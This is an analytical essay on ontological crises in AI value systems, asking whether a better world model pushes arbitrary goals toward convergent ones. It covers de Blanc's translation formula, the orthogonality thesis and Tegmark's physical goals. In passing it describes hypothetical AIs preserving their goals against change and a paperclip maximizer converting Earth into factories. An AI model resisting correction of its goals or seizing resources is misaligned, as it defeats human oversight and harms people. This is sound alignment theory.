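# Does a deeper understanding of the world push arbitrary goals toward natural or convergent ones?

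## What happens to an agent's goal when its picture of the world changes?

An agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal, and a goal is always about something, such as a warm room, the welfare of one's children, or the number of paperclips in existence. To act on the goal, the agent needs a model of the world that includes those things. The set of things and properties the agent uses to model the world is called its ontology. As the agent learns, its model improves and may no longer include the things the goal was about. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that the agent would then let its original goal turn into something simpler or more physical, such as a molecular pattern, entropy, knowledge or intelligence itself. Others expect that it would restate the goal in the new terms and keep pursuing it.

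Decision theorists write a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. The states come from the agent's ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) writes the function as U: O₀ → ℝ, where O₀ is the set of states in the agent's old model and ℝ is the real numbers. If the agent comes to believe a better model with a different set of states, O₁, then U has no values for the members of O₁. The agent may predict the results of its actions perfectly well, but it has no way to rank them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, in which a goal defined in the old ontology is no longer well defined in the new one. His example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep some region of space at a set temperature. Temperature depends on the movement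 of atoms, but the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all.

Only agents whose goals concern things outside themselves can face this crisis. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, avoids it because it tries only to maximize the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. That channel is still there whatever AIXI learns about atoms. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

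### Added detail and removed entities

Ontological refinement, the change to a more accurate or more detailed ontology, can either describe a thing in more detail or reveal that it doesn't exist. A chemist who learns that a gas is made of molecules still has the gas in her model, but now she also knows its parts. A missionary who wants to save souls and concludes that there are none has lost the object of his goal, and no arrangement of the remaining entities is obviously what he wanted.

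When a new picture of the world only adds detail to the old one, restating the goal can be almost trivial. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains only particles and no heat. Or they could conclude that the moving particles are the heat, and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters. The article recommends the second course but doesn't predict that minds will take it. It also says that an agent that stops caring about warmth altogether ends up just as consistent as one that transfers its care to moving particles, so a wish for consistency alone doesn't determine which course an agent will take.

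Some cases fall between the gas and the soul, where one old category turns out to be two. The same article mentions a species that had lumped together the heat of fireplaces and the heat of chili peppers. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives a more consequential example. An AI has the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four others. It then learns that atoms have nuclei, and that some carbon atoms have two extra neutrons. These carbon-14 atoms form the same bonds as ordinary carbon but weigh more. The old goal doesn't determine whether they count, because the old ontology had no neutrons in it, so whichever definition the AI adopts will settle what it values.

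How often such cases arise depends on which level of an agent's world model its goal refers to. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, the ones with tables and chairs in them. That is why people can keep their values when their understanding of physics changes. They add in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say what happens when the high level itself shifts radically. Their observation applies well to the gas and heat examples but hardly at all to the example of souls.

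An agent that cannot restate its goal to fit a new picture of the world may keep pursuing it anyway. Arbital describes a diamond maximizer that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the simulation. An agent that believed in quarks but gave the same score to every universe containing them would behave the same way. In both cases the goal has neither collapsed nor converged on another one, but it no longer refers to anything in the actual world.

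### Arbitrary goals and the orthogonality thesis

The standard example of an arbitrary goal is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), used it as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal and imagined a superintelligence turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. According to Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has since said that he intended a different lesson, about an AI whose own internal processes settle on some such goal. The newer name, which refers to tiny molecular squiggles, reflects that lesson.

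A machine whose final goal is paperclips wants them for their own sake. It wants steel and electricity because they help it make paperclips, so those are instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is convergent if it helps toward almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that resources, better technology and greater intelligence are convergent in this sense. Two agents may therefore behave alike for a long time while having quite different final goals, so similar behavior is weak evidence that their final goals have become more alike.

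Bostrom counts preserving one's final goals among the convergent instrumental goals. A paperclip maximizer would expect fewer paperclips if it turned itself into a lover of sunsets, so it would judge the change bad by its present standard. He allows exceptions. For example, an agent has reason to discard part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and will hardly ever affect a decision. He also notes that an agent that changes its ontology may rewrite its goal in terms of the new ontology.

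The preservation argument works when the old goal can score the options, but in an ontological crisis it can't. A paperclip maximizer has strong reason to refuse a switch to sunsets, but that reason doesn't help it choose between two definitions of "paperclip" that its old concept can't tell apart.

The paperclip maximizer illustrates Bostrom's more general orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so someone who thinks that certain goals are irrational can still accept the thesis. He grants a few constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also doesn't claim that every such agent would be easy to build.

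Yudkowsky and his co-editors distinguish two forms of the thesis in Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*. Weak orthogonality is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal, provided the goal makes sense (nobody can make the number of apples on a table both odd and even). Strong orthogonality is the claim that pursuing a given goal adds no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. They test the strong form by imagining aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. A mind that wants paperclips for their own sake should be able to find any plan that a mind working for the payment could find. The strong form would be false if wanting paperclips for their own sake required a blind spot, such as an inability to notice how pointless paperclips are, that made the mind a worse planner than one working for the payment.

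The editors do not make the orthogonality thesis true by definition. They would count it as evidence against the thesis if a mind had special trouble working out how to keep pursuing paperclips but no such trouble with some other goal. An ontological crisis could plausibly cause this trouble, since some goals might be easier than others to carry over to a new picture of the world.

The implications therefore depend on the kind of convergence someone is claiming. A law that forced every sufficiently intelligent mind toward one goal would refute both the weak and strong forms. A disadvantage for minds with odd goals would refute only the strong form, unless it grew so severe that it limited how intelligent such minds could be. A tendency among the agents that people are likely to build, or those likely to survive competition, would not refute the weak form, which only concerns what can exist.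 It may not refute the strong form either, if it comes from engineering habits rather than from the goals themselves. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer version of the same article, uses the term "pragmatic inevitability" for an extreme case of this tendency, in which almost every method of development open to humans yields an agent that behaves as if it were optimizing one particular goal.

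In the comments beneath that version, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the 99% probability Yudkowsky had given orthogonality, which he thought far too high if the claim includes efficiency. He suggested, among other things, that a system has to carry information about its goal into the parts that choose its behavior, so a more complex goal requires at least slightly more work. He did not think a little extra work would matter much. In his toy model, two projects race, each with a productivity that varies randomly by a factor of about two, and a project with a 5% handicap still has a 48% chance of winning. The handicap matters more if the race is long enough for luck to average out. Christiano offered these ideas only as possibilities, and they are best read as reasons to doubt the strong form of orthogonality, with little bearing on the weak form.

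### Kinds of thing, and the length of a description

Goals also differ in whether they refer to natural kinds or artifact kinds. A natural kind is a category whose members share a structure that exists regardless of what people think, such as gold, whose atoms all have 79 protons. An artifact kind is a category defined by function or by its makers' intentions, such as paperclips, which can be steel or plastic and almost any shape that holds paper. A commenter on Arbital's article asks whether a paperclip maximizer might interpret "paperclip" more loosely once it learns that static electricity can also hold sheets together. The same question doesn't arise for gold, because the number of protons determines what counts as gold.

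Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something in a given ontology or language. A string of a million zeros has a short description, while the record of a million coin tosses almost always needs about a million bits. Everyday English has a single word for a paperclip, but describing one in a language whose only terms were quantum fields would take an enormously long description. A change of ontology can therefore reverse which of two goals is simpler, even if the objects those goals concern stay the same.

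Theorists already use description length to weigh beliefs. In the formula for AIXI that Demski and Garrabrant reproduce, each program q that might be generating the agent's observations has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This penalizes complicated hypotheses about the environment, but the goal enters the formula as a plain sum of rewards, with no penalty for complicated goals. Anyone who thinks that a preference for short descriptions will spread from beliefs to goals needs another reason, such as the storage a goal takes up, which Bostrom discusses.

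### Five claims that are easily run together

When somebody asserts that understanding the world would change an agent's goals, the assertion may be any of the following.

1. Restatement: a goal written in the old ontology must be rewritten in the new one.
2. Change: the rewritten goal favors different outcomes from the original.
3. Shared direction: different goals change in the same way, for example by all becoming simpler.
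4. Shared endpoint: different goals finally become the same goal.
5. Human resemblance: the goal at that endpoint is something like what humans value.

Every proposed mechanism of convergence bears on restatement, change, or change in a shared direction, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next. The species that valued warmth restated its goal without losing anything. The diamond maximizer shows that restating a goal can also change it. If its definition of diamond includes carbon-14, every lump of diamond counts as it did before. If the definition excludes carbon-14, lumps made of it lose the value they had. Two diamond maximizers could make opposite choices here, which would be change without a shared direction.

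Goals that shift in the same direction need not end in the same place. A paperclip maximizer might come to want some very simple bent wire and a diamond maximizer some very simple crystal, and the two would still compete for every atom. This outcome would fit obliqueness, the claim that final goals shift with intelligence but do not all end in the same place, rather than diagonality, the claim that they tend toward a single point as intelligence grows. Convergence could also easily move goals away from human values. Christiano remarks that when he imagines orthogonality failing, he finds human values much more likely to be lost than the goal of making paperclips.

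Human Iterations' *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues that humans survive changes of worldview because no human mind has one fixed utility function. On this account, a person is made up of many partial perspectives. Some fail under the new worldview and others thrive, and as the remaining ones merge, the person's values shift. If this is the only way through an ontological crisis, then any AI able to do pioneering science must be open to drift in its values, and an AI rigid enough to keep pursuing paperclips would never make the discoveries that could make it dangerous.

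If the argument is sound, it would show that goals change, and it would threaten even weak orthogonality, since no mind could be both highly intelligent and permanently devoted to paperclips. It gives much less reason to think that goals change in a particular direction. The essayist writes that a drifting mind is "free to fall into any global attractors that might exist", and suggests that one might be a drive to keep as many options open as possible. But this doesn't show that any attractors exist, or that a mind free to fall into one would be drawn toward it. The premise is also shaky, because it rests on an informal picture of human psychology, and the case of heat shows that a value can pass through a refinement without drifting. The premise is more plausible when the new model removes an entity outright, since the old goal then has no obvious successor and something in the agent has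 to change.

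## Does translating a goal into a better model pull it anywhere?

An agent that replaces its model of the world needs a way to score the new model's states before it can act. If every sensible way of scoring them moved goals toward the same few things, a better model would produce convergence by itself. De Blanc proposed a procedure for translating a goal into a new model and worked through a numerical example, so we can check whether the procedure favors some goals over others.

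### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc keeps the old utility function, U, and adds a function φ (phi) that maps each state of the new model, O₁, to its counterpart in the old model, O₀. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U". Given a state described in quantum fields, the agent finds the old state it most resembles and uses that state's utility, so it never has to define a paperclip in terms of quantum fields.

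Often no single old state fits. De Blanc therefore lets φ return a probability for each old state, and the new score is the average of the old scores weighted by those probabilities:

U′(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) · U(r)

Here s is a new state and r runs over the old ones.

De Blanc's models are small, with a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent keeps the same sensors and actions when it changes models. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the states behave, not on their names, so that models match exactly if their structure is identical and almost exactly if it is nearly identical. He expects the old and new models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

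To find the best match, he borrows bisimulation from computer science, where two systems bisimulate each other if each can imitate the other step by step. This requires a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse of φ. φ translates a new state into an old one, the old model predicts the effect of action x, and φ⁻¹ translates that prediction into a new state. The result, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to the new model's prediction, T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar observations for the agent, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

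De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). It measures how much worse someone's predictions get if they use the probabilities Q when events really follow P. It is zero when P and Q are the same and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are the pair that minimize the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

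De Blanc's printed formula has an extra φ⁻¹ or φ at the front of the two observation terms, which makes the matrix dimensions incompatible, but in the text he compares A₀φ directly with A₁. Neither version of the total includes the utility function, so the translation depends only on the two models, not on what the agent wants.

### Four locations become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it pushes against an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc thinks it should obviously still go to the right end. He finds stopping one step short barely plausible and any other answer counterintuitive.

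He ran a hill-climbing search, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small improvements, and reported the best result of ten runs. In that result, the new ends correspond to the old ends, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle location corresponds to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The goal of standing at the right end is unchanged, still scoring 1 there and 0 everywhere else.

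De Blanc stops with that goal, but the same φ will translate any other.

| Goal in the old model | Old scores, left to right | Scores after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand at the second location | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
| Avoid the second location | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, −0.503, 0, 0 |
| Stand anywhere but the ends | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0 |
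| Get as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

A goal at an end of the corridor stays sharp because the corridor's structure makes the ends distinctive. The agent can see when it is at an end, and it can't go any further. The second location is less distinctive, so a goal there spreads onto the new middle location. The second location is still the best place to stand, but standing in the middle is now worth about half as much. The agent would therefore give up a certain stay in the middle only for a better than even chance of reaching the second location.

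The blur arises because the two corridors don't match exactly. Crossing five locations takes four steps and crossing four takes three, so no translation can reproduce every move. For example, stepping right from the new second location takes the agent to the new third. Predicting that step through the old model takes it from the old second location to the old third, which φ⁻¹ maps to the new third location with a probability of only 0.283 and to the new fourth with a probability of 0.715. De Blanc remarks that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old locations, which return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85. The translation loses most where the new model has a distinction that the old one lacked, and the new middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

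The translation doesn't push goals in a particular direction. φ does not depend on what the agent wants, and the new scores are weighted averages of the old ones, so reversing a goal reverses its translation. The agent that wants to be at the second location and the agent that wants to avoid it end up with exactly opposite scores. If the translation drew one of them toward some outcome, it would drive the other away from that outcome by the same amount.

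Any bias in the translation is toward the old model. The score of the new middle location always falls between the scores of its two neighbors, so no translated goal can make it the single best location. More generally, a state that only the new model recognizes can never score higher than the best state in the old one. A paperclip maximizer that translated its goal this way would not come to value a quantity it first learned about from quantum field theory. Its goal would not become simpler either, since writing U∘φ in the new ontology usually means describing φ as well as U.

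A long series of translations could complicate this. If each new model blurred the goal a little, fine distinctions would tend to disappear before coarse ones, and two different goals might end up being about the same coarse features of the world. The agents could still want opposite things for those features. Goals about the ends of the corridor wouldn't blur at all as long as each new model kept the ends distinct.

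A goal can be translated exactly when the new model only adds detail. Suppose the agent had discovered a lamp under the floor of each location, sometimes lit and sometimes not, which had no effect on its movements. It could ignore the lamps and keep its goal, however arbitrary. If goals converge in such cases, something other than the translation must cause it. The agent might need extra resources to store a complicated goal, have discretion over cases that the old goal left unclear, or face competitors whose goals take fewer resources to pursue.

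### Cases the old goal doesn't settle

The corridor example already involves discretion. The 0.503 gives the middle location about half credit for being the old second location, which is one way to treat a borderline case, but the agent could just as coherently give it full credit or none. The number doesn't reflect uncertainty, because the agent knows everything about the five locations and there is no hidden fact about whether the middle one is "really" the old second.

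The goal of standing at the right end has the same problem, though less obviously. In the old corridor, the right end was also the place three steps from the left end, so the old utility function gave both descriptions a score of 1. In the new corridor these are different places. An agent that had cared about the distance from the left end would now go to the fourth location, which is the answer de Blanc found barely plausible. His formula rules that answer out because the old model predicts that an agent at the goal will see the right end, and an agent at the new fourth location doesn't see it, which would make the divergence infinite. The choice therefore comes from the weight the formula gives to observations, because the old goal doesn't determine which description to keep.

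It might help to avoid defining goals over complete descriptions of the world. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) argues for assigning values directly to events, such as "there is a diamond on the table", using a version of decision theory called the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience, and it can value a table without first working out which arrangements of quarks would count as one. If an event divides into separate possibilities, its value must equal the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

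This condition rules out some translations but allows others. Suppose an agent gives "a diamond" a value of 1 and then learns that one diamond in a hundred contains carbon-14. If a is the value of an ordinary diamond and b is the value of one containing carbon-14, the condition requires that 0.99a + 0.01b = 1. The agent can satisfy this by setting both values at 1, or by setting b at 0 and a at about 1.01. A review published with Demski's essay says the framework offers at best a hint of a solution, because a full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how the agent revises their values as it learns.

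For humans, the chimpanzee is a borderline case like carbon-14. *Ontology identification*, a LessWrong version of Arbital's diamond maximizer article, points out that people used to valuing whole human minds have learned that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of those parts. Their brain architecture is similar to ours, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities also takes a position on how much chimpanzees matter. People weigh many considerations when answering that question, and a diamond maximizer might weigh just as many when deciding whether carbon-14 counts. The article suggests treating the formal problem separately. If carbon had only one isotope, an agent would still need a rule for getting from "carbon atom" to "nucleus with six protons", but it would have no borderline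 cases to decide.

### When the old object disappears

De Blanc's method also gives an answer when the new model contains nothing like what the agent wanted, and it doesn't flag the problem. Every new state must correspond to some mixture of old states, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. For example, the missionary who stops believing in souls used to model baptism as moving a person permanently from unsaved to saved, and now models it as moving a person permanently from unbaptized to baptized. The two pairs of states behave the same way, so the formula would match them, and the missionary would go on baptizing people. A high total divergence might alert him to a bad match in other cases, but here the divergence would be low.

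Arbital's advice about warmth is based on a general rule called "rescuing the utility function". The name is an analogy with the old demand that a new scientific theory "save the phenomena". For example, a theory that puts the Sun at the center must still explain why the Sun appears to rise. Similarly, if something an agent values turns out to consist of something else, the agent should by default value the new thing as it valued the old. To find a natural way to do this, the agent can ask what it would have grown up valuing if it had always known the truth. As in de Blanc's proposal, whatever plays the old role inherits the old value.

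The advice gets harder to apply when the old theory was false. Arbital imagines someone who values warmth and believes it is a fluid called caloric, as some scientists once did. On learning that caloric doesn't exist, this person could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, and value that. Or they could return to the liking for warmth they had before they heard of caloric, and attach it to moving particles. Similarly, someone who thinks goodness is whatever God wants and then loses faith could look for the nearest thing to a god, or return to the feelings that first drew them to the theory. Arbital finds the second course more appealing in both cases. The missionary might likewise remember that he had wanted people to be well, and turn to nursing.

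Only a mind with something more basic than its explicit goal can make that retreat. Arbital describes aliens with an inborn feeling that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are therefore right. When they find out that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier feeling to return to. They might accept commands from a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. An AI with only a paperclip-counting utility function would be in a similar position. If its designers had given it a rule for choosing a successor to its goal, its new goal would depend on that rule.

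An agent can't always tell whether an object has disappeared or was only described badly. Demski and Garrabrant observe that models at different levels of detail never match perfectly and may contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, because high-level models are approximations, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. The agent has to judge which is the case before it can decide whether to restate its goal or look for a replacement.

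### Choosing a measure of a good translation

The examples that writers use may make translation look easier than it is. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, says that writers usually pick cases where people already have a fairly good idea of how they would want to resolve the crisis. Heat and the corridor are both such cases. De Blanc's success with the corridor shows that his formula can reproduce one easy judgment. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would be too slow for large models.

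In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc's formula uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. His total treats the two ontologies alike, taking each in turn as the true one, but this doesn't explain why the agent should use that divergence rather than another measure. Another commenter thought it was too early to look for an algorithm when the choice of ontology raises so many unsolved philosophical problems.

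Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the objection further in the comments on *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She writes that the ideal translation would be a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure exactly. In de Blanc's terms, translating a state and then acting would give the same result as acting and then translating. Such a map exists for the lamps but not for the longer corridor, and Taylor thinks there was none for the historical changes in physics either. Translating without one requires some warping, like lining up a mental map of a house with the real house, which has more rooms and different connections between them. An agent could define a measure of warping and minimize it, but she sees no reason to trust any particular measure, and calls the choice "more of a preference than a thing rationality applies to". This is part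 of her wider argument that goals can't stay independent of intelligence.

This is a good objection to the idea that a uniquely correct translation exists, and the two readings of "right end" support it, but it doesn't show that the warping pushes goals in any particular direction. If the measure is a preference, two paperclip maximizers with different measures could end up with different goals after the same discovery, and nothing so far suggests that a diamond maximizer's goal would move closer to either of theirs. Work on natural latents, the high-level variables that different learners may have in common, could reduce this freedom by showing that some concepts have an obvious counterpart in any good model. For the choice of measure to make goals converge, agents would have to share a measure that favored some outcomes over others, for example by always preferring the translation with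 the shortest description. De Blanc's formula contains no such preference, so anyone who expects one has to explain where it would come from.

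## Are goals stated in physical quantities the only ones that stay well defined?

An agent that must translate its goal whenever its model of the world improves might do better with a goal that never needs translating. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that only goals about physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined. If he is right, such goals could stay fixed as an agent learns more, but that would not show that agents with other goals would come to adopt them.

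### From souls to arrangements of particles

Tegmark thinks that two convergent instrumental goals, improving one's model of the world and preserving one's final goal, can conflict. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about human beings to conclude that there are no souls. Tegmark suspects that other goals in everyday language, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, could also turn out to be undefined.

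The goal of winning a chess game stays well defined because it covers a short time and a familiar setting. A goal for the whole future of the universe has no such limits. Leaving quantum effects aside, Tegmark thinks a well-defined version would have to specify the arrangement of every particle at the end of time. Even that might not work, because physics may have no definite end of time, and an arrangement reached earlier usually wouldn't last. A function that scored arrangements by their goodness would have to cover more than a googolplex of them (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Most would contain no stars, planets or people, and Tegmark sees no guarantee that "good", a product of human evolution, would have a definite meaning there.

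He thinks some functions of the arrangement can probably be defined. His candidates are entropy, the fraction of all matter in the form of some organism such as humans or E. coli, the AI's ability to predict the future, the computing capacity of the universe, the amount of consciousness in it, and causal entropy, a stand-in for how many opportunities remain open. He recommends none of them. Without gravity, for example, maximum entropy means a uniform universe in which nothing changes. He knows of no final goal that is both definable and desirable. Humans seem to be a historical accident rather than the best solution to any physics problem, so an AI with a rigorous physical goal could probably pursue it better without us.

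Tegmark repeated the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017), almost word for word. He added one candidate, the number of bits needed to describe the universe, and was slightly more cautious about whether the candidates can be defined. He also asked whether increasingly intelligent beings might all converge on one goal. He called the orthogonality thesis "quite reasonable" and suggested that apparent convergence among humans, such as the growing popularity of science, may only be on subgoals. So Tegmark doesn't predict that AIs will come to want entropy, and predicting convergence from his argument requires an additional step.

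Tegmark's conclusion also leaves room for arbitrary goals. A designer with enough patience could list every arrangement of iron atoms that counts as a paperclip, and the goal of making paperclips would then be about particle arrangements but just as arbitrary as before. One item on Tegmark's list, the fraction of matter in human form, depends on what counts as human, which is no easier to settle than the moral status of chimpanzees.

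### Physicists revise their terms too

In the late eighteenth century, a goal of collecting as much caloric as possible would have looked purely physical, but it would have lost its object as the missionary's goal did. Particles, energy and entropy are better established than caloric was, but none gives the guarantee Tegmark is looking for.

The basic objects of quantum field theory are fields, which extend through all of space. Wald (2008), in *The History and Present Status of Quantum Field Theory in Curved Spacetime*, explains that a simple field behaves like an infinite collection of oscillators. The vacuum is the state in which every oscillator has its lowest energy, and physicists count each step up from it as a particle. This definition requires them to separate the field's vibrations into two parts, and the separation depends on a choice of time. Flat spacetime provides a standard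 choice, but most curved spacetimes don't, so there are many possible definitions of a particle and no reason to prefer one.

Even in flat spacetime, observers can disagree about whether particles are present. A detector that accelerates steadily through a vacuum registers a thermal bath of particles, while an unaccelerated one registers none. This is called the Unruh effect, and Crispino, Higuchi and Matsas write in *The Unruh effect and its applications* (2007) that it played a crucial part in showing that particle content depends on the observer. According to *There are no particles, there are only fields* (2012), the disagreement is not puzzling if the field is basic, because both observers then encounter the same field in different ways.

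None of this would affect a paperclip factory, since an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity produces a temperature of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kelvin. Wald considers the idea of a particle completely adequate today on scales much smaller than the Hubble radius, which is roughly 14 billion light-years. The idea becomes ambiguous for vibrations with periods of ten billion years or more, and near the Big Bang. But a goal that covers every particle in the universe until the end of time reaches those scales.

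*Emergence of particles from bosonic quantum field theory* concludes that particles exist but are not part of the theory's fundamental ontology. The same is true of paperclips. If an agent can still have a well-defined goal about particles, then a goal about paperclips can't fail to be well defined just because paperclips aren't fundamental.

Total energy is harder to define than the number of particles in a factory. Energy stays constant in ordinary physics because the laws and their background are the same at every moment. In general relativity, spacetime can change, so the background is usually not the same at every moment. Aoki (2025), in *Is energy conserved in general relativity?*, argues that the energy of matter need not stay constant in a curved spacetime and that adding the energy of gravity doesn't fix this. Physicists can define a total for a system whose surrounding spacetime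 becomes flat far away, as Erber (2019) notes in *Concerning Energy*, but they have no corresponding measure of the energy at each point. For models of the whole universe, *The relative energy of homogeneous and isotropic universes from variational principles* (2008) reports no agreement on how much energy there is, or even on what "energy" should mean.

By one account, Kenmoku's *Conservation of Energy in Black Holes and in Cosmology*, the total energy of a closed universe is zero. If so, an AI maximizing total energy would get the same score whatever it did. *On the Status of Conservation Laws in Physics* (2019) says that energy is still approximately conserved locally, so the AI could try to maximize the energy under its own control instead. But then it would have to decide what counts as its control, which physics doesn't define.

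Entropy depends on a choice of categories. In Boltzmann's formula, S = k log W, W is the number of detailed arrangements that fit a coarser description, and k is a constant. For example, a box of carbon dioxide might have a partition down the middle, with ordinary carbon in the molecules on the left and carbon-14 in an equal number on the right. Removing the partition lets the two gases mix. A physicist who distinguishes the isotopes will calculate that entropy has risen by Nk log 2, where N is the total number of molecules, while one who treats them as one gas will find no change. If the description specified every detail, W would be 1 before and after, and the entropy would be zero throughout. An entropy maximizer therefore has to decide whether carbon-14 is different from other carbon, as the diamond maximizer did. Tegmark's paper specifies coarse-grained entropy but doesn't say who chooses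 the categories.

A final theory of physics might end these revisions. Tegmark acknowledges that nobody has one yet, and an AI that found one would also need to know it was final. His claim is more plausible as a matter of degree: a goal about atoms will probably stay well defined through more discoveries than a goal about souls.

### How much precision a choice needs

An agent only needs to rank the options it can bring about, not score every possible arrangement of particles, and a rough concept is often enough for that. In Tegmark's own example, people prefer their hometown as it is to the same particles after a hydrogen bomb, and they don't have to know exactly where the town ends. He also recommends building "kindergarten ethics" into machines, for example by making an autopilot that won't fly an airliner into a mountain. Engineers could do this without defining a mountain in terms of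 particles.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer isn't sure whether bent staples are paperclips. Plan A would produce 1,000,000 clear paperclips and 100 bent staples, and plan B would produce 1,000 clear paperclips and 5,000 bent staples. If a staple can count for anything from zero to one, plan A scores at least 1,000,000 and plan B at most 6,000, so the agent can choose A without settling the question. It needs to settle it only if the ranges overlap. For example, plan A's range overlaps with that of a plan C that would produce a billion bent staples and no clear paperclips, because plan C could score anything from zero to a billion.

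A powerful optimizer will find plans like C whenever borderline objects take fewer resources to make than clear ones. Vagueness may therefore do little harm to a weak agent but determine what a strong one does, which partly supports Tegmark. Still, the agent would only have to decide whether staples count as paperclips, and it could do that without giving up paperclips to pursue entropy.

Tegmark's worry about strange universes applies less to arbitrary goals than to human ones. We can't easily say how good a universe without stars or people would be, but a paperclip maximizer can score a universe without paperclips as zero. A goal can also be well defined even if time has no end. *A Somewhat Vague Proposal for Grounding Ethics in Physics*, a forum post that takes up Tegmark's argument, suggests specifying the universe's whole history instead of its last state. A paperclip maximizer could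 similarly add up the years that each paperclip exists, although it would need a further rule if the total could be infinite.

### Why a definable goal need not attract anyone

Even if physical goals were the only ones sure to last, the AI that had stopped believing in souls would have no reason to adopt a physical goal. A universe at maximum entropy is worth nothing under its old goal, because no souls reach heaven there. If the AI still gave souls a tiny chance of existing, it would have reason under its old goal to act on that chance, much as the diamond maximizer acted on an imagined universe outside the simulation.

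Tegmark recognizes that understanding a goal is different from wanting it. In *Friendly AI* (2017), an excerpt from his book, he points out that people know what their least favorite politicians want without coming to want it themselves. An AI could likewise know that entropy has a precise definition without wanting to increase it.

Tegmark's evidence that intelligent beings abandon their goals is mixed. He notes that humans use contraception even though evolution shaped them to reproduce, and suggests that an AI might come to find its programmed goal just as banal. But he also observes that people have no feelings about their genes and for most of history didn't know they had any. Spreading their genes was never their goal, so they didn't abandon it. They kept the desires they did have, including for sex, after learning how those desires evolved, which looks more like goal retention than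 goal loss. Tegmark also points out that children outgrow interests such as *Teletubbies*. This shows that goals can change as a mind develops, but not that they move toward physical quantities.

Definability would affect what agents want only if something selected for it. Engineers might be able to program only goals they could define exactly, or they might give an AI a rule for replacing a goal that stops being well defined with one that always will be. Competition might also remove agents whose goals no longer guided them. None of these would single out one goal, because minimizing entropy is as well defined as maximizing it. Tegmark finds it hard to see why any one physical quantity would stand out as the right interpretation of "utility".

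### Goals about computation

An agent might state its goals in mathematical terms, which physicists can't revise. A commenter suggested something like this in reply to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that increasingly intelligent AIs might become squiggle maximizers. The commenter starts from the idea in decision theory that an agent is an algorithm rather than any particular machine running it. Two computers running the same program on the same input produce the same output, so the program's choice is a choice for both. The commenter then extends this idea to goals, which would concern the behavior of algorithms or the properties of mathematical structures instead of the arrangement of matter.

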